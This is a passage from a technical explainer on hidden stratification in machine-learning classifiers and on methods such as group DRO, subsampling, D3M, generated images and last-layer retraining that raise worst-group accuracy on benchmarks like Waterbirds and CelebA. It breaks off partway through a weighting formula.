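# Refitting machine-learning models with discovered subpopulations to improve accuracy on underperforming groups

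## Why can an accurate model still fail some groups?

A classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts inputs, such as photographs or X-rays, into classes. Developers usually judge it by its average accuracy, the share of test examples it classifies correctly. A model with high average accuracy can still misclassify most of the examples in some recognisable group. One remedy is to refit the model with discovered subpopulations. Developers identify the groups it handles badly, use that knowledge to retrain all or part of the model, and check whether its accuracy on those groups has improved.

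A much-cited medical example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) audited a neural network for reading chest X-rays, using CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist looked through the network's errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed belonged to patients without a drain. The radiologist then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether they showed a drain, and the team scored the two groups separately. They used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with the disease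 above a random one without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The overall AUC was 0.87, in line with the published figure for this kind of network, but it was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

Doctors insert a chest drain after diagnosing a pneumothorax, so an X-ray that shows one comes from a patient already being treated. Patients without drains, whom a missed diagnosis could kill, made up only a fifth of the pneumothorax cases in the test set. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues called the general problem hidden stratification, meaning that a class contains subclasses the labels do not record and a model performs unevenly across them. They also found it in a hip-fracture model, which caught 98.1% of all fractures but 90.0% of the subtle ones. Splitting the results by age, sex and other recorded facts may not reveal such subclasses. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis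 in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to sort chest X-rays into subgroups. A model for detecting enlarged hearts scored under 60% on some subgroups and around 90% on most, but splitting the X-rays by each of the 20 recorded attributes did not reveal any group with scores that low.

Many newer systems still detect pneumothorax better when the patient has a chest drain, though the size of the gap depends on the model and on how researchers measure it. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, tested eight large pretrained image models on small pneumothoraces. With a simple linear classifier fitted on top, the models caught 84% to 97% of the cases with a drain and 44% to 58% of those without. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for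 Chest X-rays*, tested six models trained on images paired with text, and five did better when the pneumothorax cases had drains. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found a much smaller gap in one of those six, with an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. However, they also split the films without pneumothorax by whether a drain was present. This can hide a model's reliance on drains, because a drain can't help distinguish films that all have one or all lack one. The drain labels for the films without pneumothorax also came from a program, which had missed a drain in three of the five images the team inspected.

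### Groups, averages and mixtures

A group, or subpopulation, is a subset of the data whose members share some property. Most of the research defines groups by combining the class label with a second attribute, so two classes and two attribute values give four groups. For example, patients can be grouped by whether they have a pneumothorax and whether they have a drain. The attribute is often spuriously correlated with the label, meaning that the correlation holds in the training data but may not hold when the model is used.

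Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It searches for the model parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over all training examples, where loss is a number that grows as predictions get worse. Let $\alpha_g$ be the share of the training data that belongs to group $g$, and $L_g(\theta)$ the average loss on that group. The quantity that ERM minimises is then

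$$\sum_g \alpha_g L_g(\theta),$$

and each group counts in proportion to its size. Worst-group accuracy (WGA) ignores size altogether. It is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst:

$$\mathrm{WGA} = \min_g \ \mathrm{accuracy}_g .$$

Why should anyone care about the minimum, if the weak group is rare? One answer is fairness or safety, as with the undrained patients. Another is that the group may not stay rare. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, describe the training data as a mixture of group distributions $P_g$, and the data that the model meets in use as a mixture of the same distributions with other weights:

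$$P_{\text{train}}=\sum_g \alpha_g P_g, \qquad P_{\text{use}}=\sum_g \beta_g P_g .$$

This is subpopulation shift. The films of undrained patients look as they always did, but an emergency department that sees people before treatment gets far more of them. (Yang and colleagues distinguish four kinds of shift, according to whether the trouble lies with a spurious correlation, a rare attribute, a rare class or an attribute absent from training.)

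The developer seldom knows the weights $\beta_g$ in advance, and so might want a model that does tolerably under the worst of them. That sounds like a search over infinitely many mixtures. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, use a short argument to reduce it to a handful of comparisons. The loss under any mixture is $\sum_g \beta_g L_g(\theta)$, a weighted average of the group losses, and a weighted average can never exceed its largest term. It reaches that term when all the weight sits on the worst group. Hence

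$$\max_{\beta}\sum_g \beta_g L_g(\theta)=\max_g L_g(\theta),$$

and a model that minimises the loss of its worst group also minimises the worst loss over all mixtures. Suppose a model errs on 5% of one group and 40% of another. A 90:10 mix gives an error of 8.5%, an even mix 22.5%, and no mix gives more than 40%. Read in terms of accuracy, WGA is a guarantee: however the proportions change, average accuracy cannot fall below it.

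The guarantee holds only for the listed groups, and only while the makeup of each group stays the same. Listing the groups can be difficult, because the model may perform worst for people at an intersection of age, race and income that nobody thought to check. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, therefore drop the list and take the worst case over every subpopulation above a minimum size. The developer must still choose that size and the attributes that define the subpopulations. With a minimum size of 5%, the method estimates the expected loss for each combination of attributes and averages it over the 5% of the population where it is highest. A smaller minimum size gives a more pessimistic estimate.

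### Waterbirds and CelebA

Much of the experimental work uses two image datasets. Sagawa and colleagues built one of them, Waterbirds, to have a spurious correlation of known strength. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so that the rare groups are large enough to measure.

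CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits that others had assembled earlier. The task is to say whether the person is blond, and the second attribute is whether the dataset records the person as a man or a woman. The group sizes, which *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists in full, are these:

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
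| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 44.0% | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 41.1% | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,480 |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 0.85% | 180 |

A model that ignores the bird and looks only at the background would be right 95% of the time on the Waterbirds training mix, but its worst-group accuracy (WGA) would be zero. Its adjusted accuracy, which weights every group equally, would be 50%. CelebA allows a similar shortcut. Only 2% of the men in its training set are blond, so a model that labels every man as not blond would seldom be wrong about men.

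Real networks learn a mix of such shortcuts and the intended task. Sagawa and colleagues used ERM to train a standard image network, ResNet-50, on each dataset. On Waterbirds, its average accuracy, weighted by the training proportions, was 97.3%, and its WGA was 60.0%. On CelebA, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. The same problem occurs with text. In MultiNLI, a model must judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and words like "never" are associated with contradiction in the training data. A language model averaged 82.5% on this task, with a WGA of 65.7%.

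In CelebA, such a failure has little effect on average accuracy. The worst group is typically blond men, who make up 0.85% of the training images. If a model misclassifies 58.9% of them, those mistakes account for about half a percentage point (0.0085 × 58.9) of the model's 5.2% average error. Correcting all of them would raise average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.3%, a gain that a slightly better network or a longer training run might also produce.

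In these experiments, the networks trained with ERM classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly in every group, including the small group of blond men. But they fitted the 1,387 blond men in a way that did not carry over to new ones, so the gap appeared only at test time. A developer who checked training accuracy for each group would have found nothing wrong.

Both datasets are still in regular use. *SAGE* (2026) reports results on both, and *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) again finds that blond men are usually the worst group on CelebA, now for models that use both images and text. One weakness of the benchmark is sampling error. At an accuracy of 41%, a test group of 180 images gives a standard error of nearly four points ($\sqrt{0.41\times0.59/180}\approx0.037$), so a difference of two or three points between methods on a single run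 means very little.

### Imbalance and inherent hardness

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two causes of performance gaps between groups. One is imbalance, where a group is so rare that errors on it have little effect on the average loss that training minimises. The other is inherent hardness, where a group resembles another class so closely that no model can do well on it.

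A simple example of imbalance uses points (x, y) on a plane. Most of the positive class clusters around (4, 4), and a rare part of it clusters around (−4, 2). The negative class mirrors this, with a common cluster at (−4, −4) and a rare one at (4, −2). Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), fitting a straight boundary with weights of limited size, concentrates on the large clusters and ends up close to predicting the class from the sign of x + y. That sum is 8 for the common positives, which is right, and −2 for the rare ones, which is wrong. As the rare share shrinks towards zero, so does the accuracy on the rare cluster. The sign of 4y − x would work for all four clusters, since it gives 12 for both positive clusters and −12 for both negative ones. Training that minimises the worst group's loss finds this boundary if it is given group labels, and refitting can repair this kind of gap.

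Sohoni and colleagues define inherent hardness as the lowest worst-group error that any model can attain. Reweighting the data does not lower it. It cannot be measured directly, but it can be no higher than the worst-group error of the best model found so far. When Sagawa and colleagues trained the same type of network on CelebA with group labels, worst-group accuracy reached 88.9%, so at most about 11 points of the original 59-point error could be inherent.

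A developer cannot identify the cause by counting examples. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also studied MURA, a set of bone and joint X-rays, and examined three kinds of abnormality. Metal hardware was the rarest, at 11%, yet the model did very well on it (AUC 0.98). Degenerative joint disease was the most common, at 43%, but the model's AUC on it was only 0.76. The signs of this disease are subtle, and the original labels marked only 60% of cases as abnormal. Refitting on the same labels will not correct those errors. *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling* (2025) notes that differences in difficulty can persist even in a perfectly balanced dataset.

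In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence. They kept the training set the same size and varied one group's share of it from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model did equally well on old patients whether or not this round of training included any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had trained on none of them. Neither a group's rarity nor its poor starting performance reliably predicted whether more data would help. Alloula and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's internal features. When these features barely distinguish two groups, training on examples of one also helps the other. Their groups divide the data by an attribute alone, such as age, rather than by attribute and label together, so the result does not contradict the gains on blond men. But it is evidence against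 routinely collecting more data from every weak group.

The drain case probably involves both causes. Li, Dapamede and colleagues compared small pneumothoraces with and without a drain, so size alone cannot explain why the models missed so many more of those without one. Reliance on the drain is the likelier reason. But when the same models had to outline the collapsed region, they did badly whether or not a drain was present, which suggests that small pneumothoraces are hard to see in any film. Refitting should help with the reliance on drains but may do little about the difficulty of seeing small pneumothoraces.

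In practice, developers find out by experiment how much of an accuracy gap they can close. They find or label the groups by hand, with simple rules, or with an algorithm that estimates them, and refit the model using those labels. Then they measure each group's accuracy on test examples whose true groups they know.

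## How is a model retrained when the groups are labelled?

When every training example has a group label as well as a class label, developers can use the group labels to change the training data or the quantity that training minimises. The finished classifier takes only the input itself, such as an X-ray or a sentence, so nobody has to know which group a new case belongs to.

### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst group, which equals the worst loss under any mixture of the groups. Training can therefore search for the worst mixture and the best parameters at the same time:

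$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta),$$

where the weights $q_g$ are never negative and add up to 1. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues adjusts both a little at a time. One step goes like this:

1. Pick a group $g$ at random, draw a training example from it and compute the model's loss $\ell$ on that example.
2. Multiply the group's weight by the exponential of the loss: $q_g \leftarrow q_g \, e^{\eta_q \ell}$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size.
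3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Change the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, in proportion to the group's weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \, q_g \nabla \ell$.

In practice, each step uses a batch of examples, so several weights can change at once. Suppose two groups have weights of 0.5 each and losses of 0.2 and 1.0, and the step size is 1. The weights become $0.5e^{0.2}\approx0.61$ and $0.5e^{1.0}\approx1.36$. Dividing by their sum, 1.97, gives 0.31 and 0.69, so the second group has more than twice as much influence on the parameters as the first. If the losses stayed the same, another update would give 0.17 and 0.83. Once the second group's loss falls below the first's, the weights start to move back toward equality.

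An earlier version of group DRO picked the group with the worst average loss at every step, but Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. The gradual update adds less than 5% to ordinary training time. They also proved that it converges when the loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the parameters. Neural networks do not meet this condition, so the evidence for using the update on them comes from experiments.

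### Why group DRO needs regularisation

In the first experiments on CelebA, the network trained with group DRO had a worst-group accuracy (WGA) of 41.1%, the same as with empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Both networks were large enough to fit nearly every training example, so their training loss was close to zero in every group. A model with zero loss in every group is optimal for both methods. Group DRO can only help by giving more weight to groups with high training loss, and no group had high training loss here.

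Regularisation, which here means anything that stops the network from fitting the training data perfectly, restores the difference. Sagawa and colleagues tried two forms. One was an L2 penalty, which adds $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss to discourage large parameters. They raised $\lambda$ from its usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The other was early stopping, which ended training after one pass through the images or three through the text. The table gives WGA on the test sets, in per cent.

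| Training | Dataset | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong L2 penalty | Waterbirds | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Strong L2 penalty | CelebA | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Regularisation on its own made ERM worse on the image datasets. When a network cannot fit every training example, ERM misclassifies examples from the small groups because they contribute so little to the average loss. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM correctly classified 35.7% of the training examples in its worst group, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. The penalty did not help on MultiNLI, where only early stopping worked.

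Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test. In the penalised Waterbirds model, accuracy fell by 15.4 points for the smallest group and by 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant chosen by trial. With $C=2$, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training gives the small group more weight. WGA rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, but only from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. Setting $C=4$ was too high, and improved the small groups but made the large ones worse. The best settings from a wider search gave a WGA of 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI.

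These results depend on careful tuning. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022) ran group DRO on Waterbirds for longer. After about 100 passes through the data, WGA on the validation set became unstable, while training accuracy stayed close to 100%. They reduced the problem by applying group DRO to the last layer only. A developer needs enough validation examples from every group to choose a penalty or a stopping point. Waterbirds has relatively many, with 133 waterbirds on land for validation and only 56 for training. Sagawa and colleagues warned that tuning on a skewed validation set might be harder and noisier.

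Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested that harder situation, using little data and keeping the spurious correlation just as strong in the validation set. Tuning became unreliable because so few validation examples came from the small groups. Group DRO, applied to networks that had already learned the shortcut, generally did worse than methods that first analyse which features the network relies on.

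Group DRO can tolerate some error in how the groups are defined. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues withheld the gender attribute and instead supplied a related one, whether the person was wearing lipstick, along with four irrelevant ones (eyeglasses, smiling, double chin and oval face). Combined with hair colour, these five attributes define 64 groups. WGA on the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when group DRO used the gender attribute and 37.8% for ERM.

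### Reweighting and subsampling

A simpler approach sets the weights in advance from the size of each group. Reweighting multiplies the loss on each example by $1/\hat p_g$, where $\hat p_g$ is its group's share of the training data, so every group contributes equally to the total. In CelebA, each blond man gets a weight of about 117 and each non-blond woman about 2.3. Developers can instead leave the loss unchanged and draw examples from every group equally often. The two methods are equivalent in expectation, as *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) points out for balancing classes.

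Subsampling shrinks every group to the size of the smallest by discarding examples at random, once, before training starts. This leaves 5,548 of the 162,770 training images in CelebA (3.4%) and 224 of the 4,795 in Waterbirds.

For large networks, discarding 95% of the data can work better than reweighting. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained networks of different widths on CelebA with the reweighted loss. The narrowest had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. Networks wide enough to fit all the training data had worst-group errors above 60%, although their average accuracy was better.

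The proposed explanation is that large networks tend towards the solution that requires the least memorising. A network can fit the Waterbirds training set by learning the backgrounds and memorising the 240 birds that appear on the wrong one. It can also learn to recognise the birds and memorise the ones that are hard to identify. If backgrounds are much easier to tell apart than birds, learning the backgrounds leaves fewer examples to memorise. Reweighting doesn't change this, because the network can still memorise the 240 images, and their loss then drops to zero whatever their weight. After subsampling, the background matches the bird only half the time, so a network that relied on it would have to memorise half the training set. In simulations with groups of equal size, increasing model size no longer reduced accuracy on the worst group.

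If a straight boundary can separate the classes, logistic regression without regularisation converges to the boundary with the widest margin. That boundary depends on where the nearest examples lie, so giving examples different positive weights doesn't change it. Subsampling can change it by removing some of the nearest examples.

To compare these methods fairly, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method on each dataset and ran each combination five times. Besides the three datasets already described, they used CivilComments, a set of online comments to be classified as toxic or not. Many of the toxic comments mention an identity, such as a religion or a sex. The table shows the average WGA in per cent.

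| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Reweighting groups | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Subsampling groups | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Among the three methods that use group labels, the only statistically significant difference was on MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying subsampling first, partly because it needs little regularisation. When they allowed only weak regularisation, average worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points for subsampling, 10.3 for group DRO and 12 for reweighting.

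They also recommend subsampling for its speed. One pass through the data took about 5 minutes with subsampling and 39 minutes with group DRO. But a subsampled dataset may need many more passes. On Waterbirds, the best subsampled model came after about 175 passes through 224 images, and the best group DRO model came after 6 passes through 4,795 images. Subsampling therefore took roughly 39,000 image views and group DRO 29,000, so there was no saving on that dataset.

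The ERM row is surprisingly strong, with 79.7% on CelebA compared with 41.1% in the standard training of Sagawa and colleagues. Idrissi and colleagues chose the settings and stopping point of every method, including ERM, by its WGA on a validation set with group labels. Much of the benefit of group labels can evidently come from using them to choose the model, without any special training method.

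MultiNLI was different because only about 7% of its training examples contain one of the negation words, such as "never", that define its groups. The shortcut works on a small part of the data, so the network has to learn other features anyway. Subsampling raises the share of examples with a negation word to half and removes most of the useful variety. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that this loss cancels the gain from breaking the correlation. Sagawa and colleagues had already found that drawing equally from every group gave a WGA of 64.8% on MultiNLI, slightly below ERM.

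Better fixed weights might not solve the problem either. Sagawa and colleagues proved that for convex losses, some fixed set of weights always gives the same solution as group DRO. They also constructed a non-convex example with two data points in which no fixed weights give that solution. Group DRO's worst loss was 0.6, while every weighting led to 1.0. Even when suitable weights exist, finding them is as hard as running group DRO.

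Subsampling is a sensible starting point when the shortcut is dominant and the budget is limited. Group DRO is worth the extra tuning when the shortcut affects only a small part of the data, or when the smallest group is so small that subsampling would leave almost no training data.

### When only some of the group labels exist

Developers who know the classes but not the second attribute can still balance the classes. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that upweighting the smaller class or sampling from it more often raised WGA at first on CelebA and CivilComments, but as training continued, WGA collapsed to about the level of a model with no balancing. They think the network overfitted the small group inside the smaller class, such as the blond men, after training on their images repeatedly. They trained for longer than usual, and well-timed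 early stopping seems to prevent the collapse.

Discarding examples from the larger class avoids that repetition, but it can also shrink a group that is already rare. In CelebA, the rare blond men belong to the smaller class, so they all stay and their share of the data rises from 0.85% to about 2.9%. In Waterbirds, landbirds are the larger class, and cutting them to the number of waterbirds leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water, which lowered WGA. LaBonte and colleagues had better results on Waterbirds and CivilComments when they discarded only part of the larger class and drew more often from the smaller one to make up the remaining difference.

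*Mind the GAP* describes a way to refit the whole network when a small set of examples has full group labels and the main training set has none. The method starts from a network trained with ERM and adds a second loss, computed on the small labelled set. Each group $g$ in that set gets a weight proportional to $(N/N_g)^{\gamma}$, where $N$ is the size of the set, $N_g$ is the number of examples from the group and $\gamma$ is at least 1. At $\gamma=1$, a group half as large gets twice the weight. Because the network could easily memorise so few examples, the method computes this loss after shifting the parameters slightly in the direction that raises it most. This favours parameters for which the loss stays low when they change slightly. Refitting the whole network this way gave a higher WGA than refitting only the last layer.

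### Removing harmful examples

Subsampling discards examples from the large groups at random. With D3M, which Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) describe in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, developers discard the ones that do the most damage. The method first estimates a coefficient $\tau(z)_i$ for every training example $i$ and validation example $z$. It measures how much training on $i$ raises the model's confidence in the correct answer for $z$. Averaging over the validation examples in group $g$ gives $\tau(g)_i$, the effect of example $i$ on that group. The score of a training example is then

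$$A_i=\sum_g w_g\,\tau(g)_i, \qquad w_g=\frac{e^{L_g}}{\sum_{h} e^{L_{h}}},$$

so groups with a high loss $L_g$ count for more. Two groups with losses of 0.2 and 1.0 get weights of 0.31 and 0.69, as in the group DRO example above. Suppose an image has a coefficient of +0.02 for the first group and −0.03 for the second. Its score is 0.31 × 0.02 − 0.69 × 0.03, or about −0.014. D3M removes every example with a negative score and trains a new model on the rest in the ordinary way.

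Only the validation set needs group labels, so the method requires far fewer of them than group DRO. It takes more computation, however, because Jain and colleagues estimated the coefficients from 100 models, each trained on half the data. The method also suits developers who send their data to an outside service and have no control over the training.

The main example in the D3M paper is a version of CelebA in which the model must tell young people from old. Young women and old men outnumber young men and old women by four to one. Standard training (empirical risk minimization, or ERM) had a worst-group accuracy of 56.7%. Balancing the groups by subsampling removed 30,000 images and raised worst-group accuracy to 68.5%. D3M removed about 10,000 images and reached 75.6%, the same as reweighting with group labels for the full training set.

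Jain and colleagues then looked at which images had the lowest scores. CelebA records many other attributes, so they could average the scores over subpopulations such as young people with grey hair. They picked the five with the lowest averages:

- young people with grey hair
- young people with blond hair
- old people with a five o'clock shadow
- old people with bushy eyebrows
- old people with sideburns

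Removing all five subpopulations from the training set and retraining raised WGA from 56.7% to 68.4%. The harm was therefore concentrated in a few subpopulations that a person can recognise and check, although removing individual images worked better than removing whole subpopulations. Many images in the lowest-scoring subpopulations also had wrong labels. For example, CelebA recorded some platinum-blond people as grey-haired. Part of the improvement may come from removing mislabelled images, so correcting their labels might have worked as well.

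On the hair-colour task, D3M raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 90.0%, close to group DRO's 90.6%. On Waterbirds, Jain and colleagues reported 87.2% for D3M and only 72.5% for group DRO, although Idrissi and colleagues had obtained 87.1% with group DRO on the same dataset. Jain and colleagues used a smaller network and tuned group DRO jointly with three other methods, whereas Idrissi and colleagues tuned each method separately. Such a large gap between the two group DRO results is a reason to distrust rankings based on a single study.

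D3M also improved results on some classes of ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Red wolves were divided into two groups by coat colour, and accuracy on the worse-performing group rose from 22.6% to 52.4%. The exact figures are uncertain because each class had only 50 test images.

### Adding generated images

Unlike these methods, *SAGE* (2026) uses an image generator to give the network new pictures, such as one of a blond man. It was designed for data without group labels, so it first sorts the images within each class into clusters of similar pictures and uses these clusters in place of groups. It then fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 1.5, a public text-to-image model, on the training set and adds a new "word" to the model's vocabulary for each cluster. A prompt that combines "waterbird" with the word for a cluster of forest scenes produces waterbirds in forests.

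SAGE merges clusters whose words have become nearly identical, and generates as many new images as there are real ones. It samples clusters in inverse proportion to their size, so a cluster of 25 images is sampled four times as often as one of 100. By the paper's estimate, this raises waterbirds on land from 1.2% to 12.5% of the Waterbirds training data. SAGE trains an ordinary ERM model on the real and generated images, then generates a second, balanced set and uses it to refit the last layer.

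Compared with empirical risk minimization (ERM), the full method raised worst-group accuracy from 73.2% to 89.5% on Waterbirds, from 44.6% to 85.7% on CelebA, and from 64.2% to 79.1% on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs that tests whether a model recognizes the animals against an unfamiliar background. On CelebA, average accuracy dropped.

Most of the improvement came from refitting the last layer. Without that step, the added images raised WGA by 4.3 points on Waterbirds, 5.2 on CelebA and 6.1 on MetaShift. The Waterbirds gain comes from a single run and could be chance, since ERM's results there had a standard deviation of 4.2 points across runs. The evidence is stronger on CelebA. When the researchers refitted the last layer of both networks on the same real images, the network that had also trained on generated images scored 18.5 points higher than the one that had not. On Waterbirds,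 the difference was only 0.6 points.

WGA also varied with the source and number of the images. Images from the original generator, without fine-tuning, lowered WGA on Waterbirds from 73.2% to 70.5%. With the fine-tuned generator, adding a quarter as many images as the real dataset contained lowered it to 65.9%, and adding half as many left it unchanged. These were also single runs.

Generating training images makes most sense when a group has too few real examples to learn from and the generator can already depict the subject well. The second condition may not hold for medical images. On a set of skin-lesion photographs, SAGE had an AUC of 0.578, better than group DRO's 0.364 but not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The researchers also did not measure how often a generated image showed the class in its prompt. An image labelled as a waterbird is mislabelled if the bird looks like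 a landbird. Fine-tuning and image generation took about 17 GPU-hours for Waterbirds and 152 for CelebA.

Developers who already have group labels can skip the clustering step or limit it to known groups. SAGE's comparison includes one such method, Clustered DreamBooth, with a worst-group accuracy of 88.1% on Waterbirds and 84.1% on CelebA. Idrissi and colleagues used subsampling, which generates no images, and reached 89.1% and 85.6% on the same datasets.

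## When is retraining only the last layer enough?

Most layers of a neural-network classifier turn the input into a list of numbers called features. ResNet-50 produces 2,048 of them for each image. For each class, the last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If the features already describe both the bird and the background in a photo, retraining only the last layer may be enough.

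### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, built a method on this idea and called it deep feature reweighting. It has four steps:

1. Train the whole network with ERM, without using group labels.
2. Freeze the network and compute the features of a small held-out set that has group labels.
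3. Subsample that set so that every group is as large as the smallest.
4. Discard the old last layer and fit a new one to the balanced examples by logistic regression.

Kirichenko and colleagues ran the last two steps ten times with different random draws and averaged the weights. On Waterbirds, each draw contains about 500 images, far fewer than the 2,048 features, so the new layer could fit the images using chance patterns. An L1 penalty, which adds the absolute value of every weight to the loss, counters this by pushing many weights to zero. WGA on Waterbirds was 92.9% with the penalty and 87.7% without it.

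The held-out examples came from each dataset's validation set. The table gives WGA on the test sets, in per cent.

| Dataset | ERM | Deep feature reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

Deep feature reweighting came within three points of group DRO on every dataset, although it used group labels only for the validation set. It has one setting to tune, the strength of the penalty, and fitting the layer takes minutes even with a million images. Its average accuracy was up to five points lower than ERM's. The Waterbirds comparison slightly favours deep feature reweighting, because the validation set has more waterbirds on land than the training set that group DRO used.

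The last layer should be retrained on examples that the network has not trained on. When Kirichenko and colleagues drew the balanced set from the training data instead, WGA fell from 88.3% to 80.7% on CelebA and from 70.1% to 58.0% on CivilComments. They think this happens because a network produces different features for images it has already fitted than for new images from the same group. This explanation is supported by a further experiment, in which they removed the rare groups from the network's training data and used them only to fit the last layer. WGA on CelebA was then 89.0%, although the network had learned its features without any blond men.

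### Useful features with the wrong weights

Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that empirical risk minimization (ERM) usually learns the features a rare group needs but gives them too little weight. To test this, they made versions of Waterbirds that varied how often the birds appeared on their usual background, then measured worst-group accuracy (WGA) on ordinary test images and on the same birds against plain grey.

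| Training birds on their usual background | WGA, ordinary test images | WGA, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

The network in the last row trained on no images of birds on the wrong background, and it misclassified most of the test images in its worst group. But when the background was grey, it recognised birds almost as well as the network trained on balanced backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the score for a whole image was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. A strong score for the background can therefore outweigh a correct score for the bird. Reducing the weights on the background features would correct this mistake.

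All three networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so some of the useful features may have come from that pretraining. When the researchers skipped the Waterbirds training and fitted a last layer to the ImageNet network's features, WGA was still 88.7%. The same procedure gave only 73.1% on CelebA, so ordinary training on the portraits contributed more there.

### Retraining with less group information

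Class-balanced last-layer retraining, which LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar proposed in 2023, needs only class labels. The developer balances the classes, such as blond and not blond, in the held-out set and fits a new last layer to the balanced data. The groups within each class can still differ greatly in size.

Automatic feature reweighting also uses the network's errors. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train a network with ERM on 80% of the training data and refit its last layer on the other 20%. Let $\hat p_i$ be the probability that the network gives to the correct class $y_i$ of held-out example $i$. The weight of that example in the new loss is

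$$\mu_i=\frac{\beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\,e^{-\gamma \hat p_j}},$$

where $\beta_y$ is one divided by the number of held-out examples in class $y$. The temperature parameter $\gamma$ controls how much extra weight goes to examples that the network predicts badly. Suppose $\gamma=4$ and two examples belong to the same class. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.10 for one and 0.95 for the other, the ratio of their weights is

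$$\frac{e^{-4\times0.10}}{e^{-4\times0.95}}=e^{3.4}\approx 30,$$

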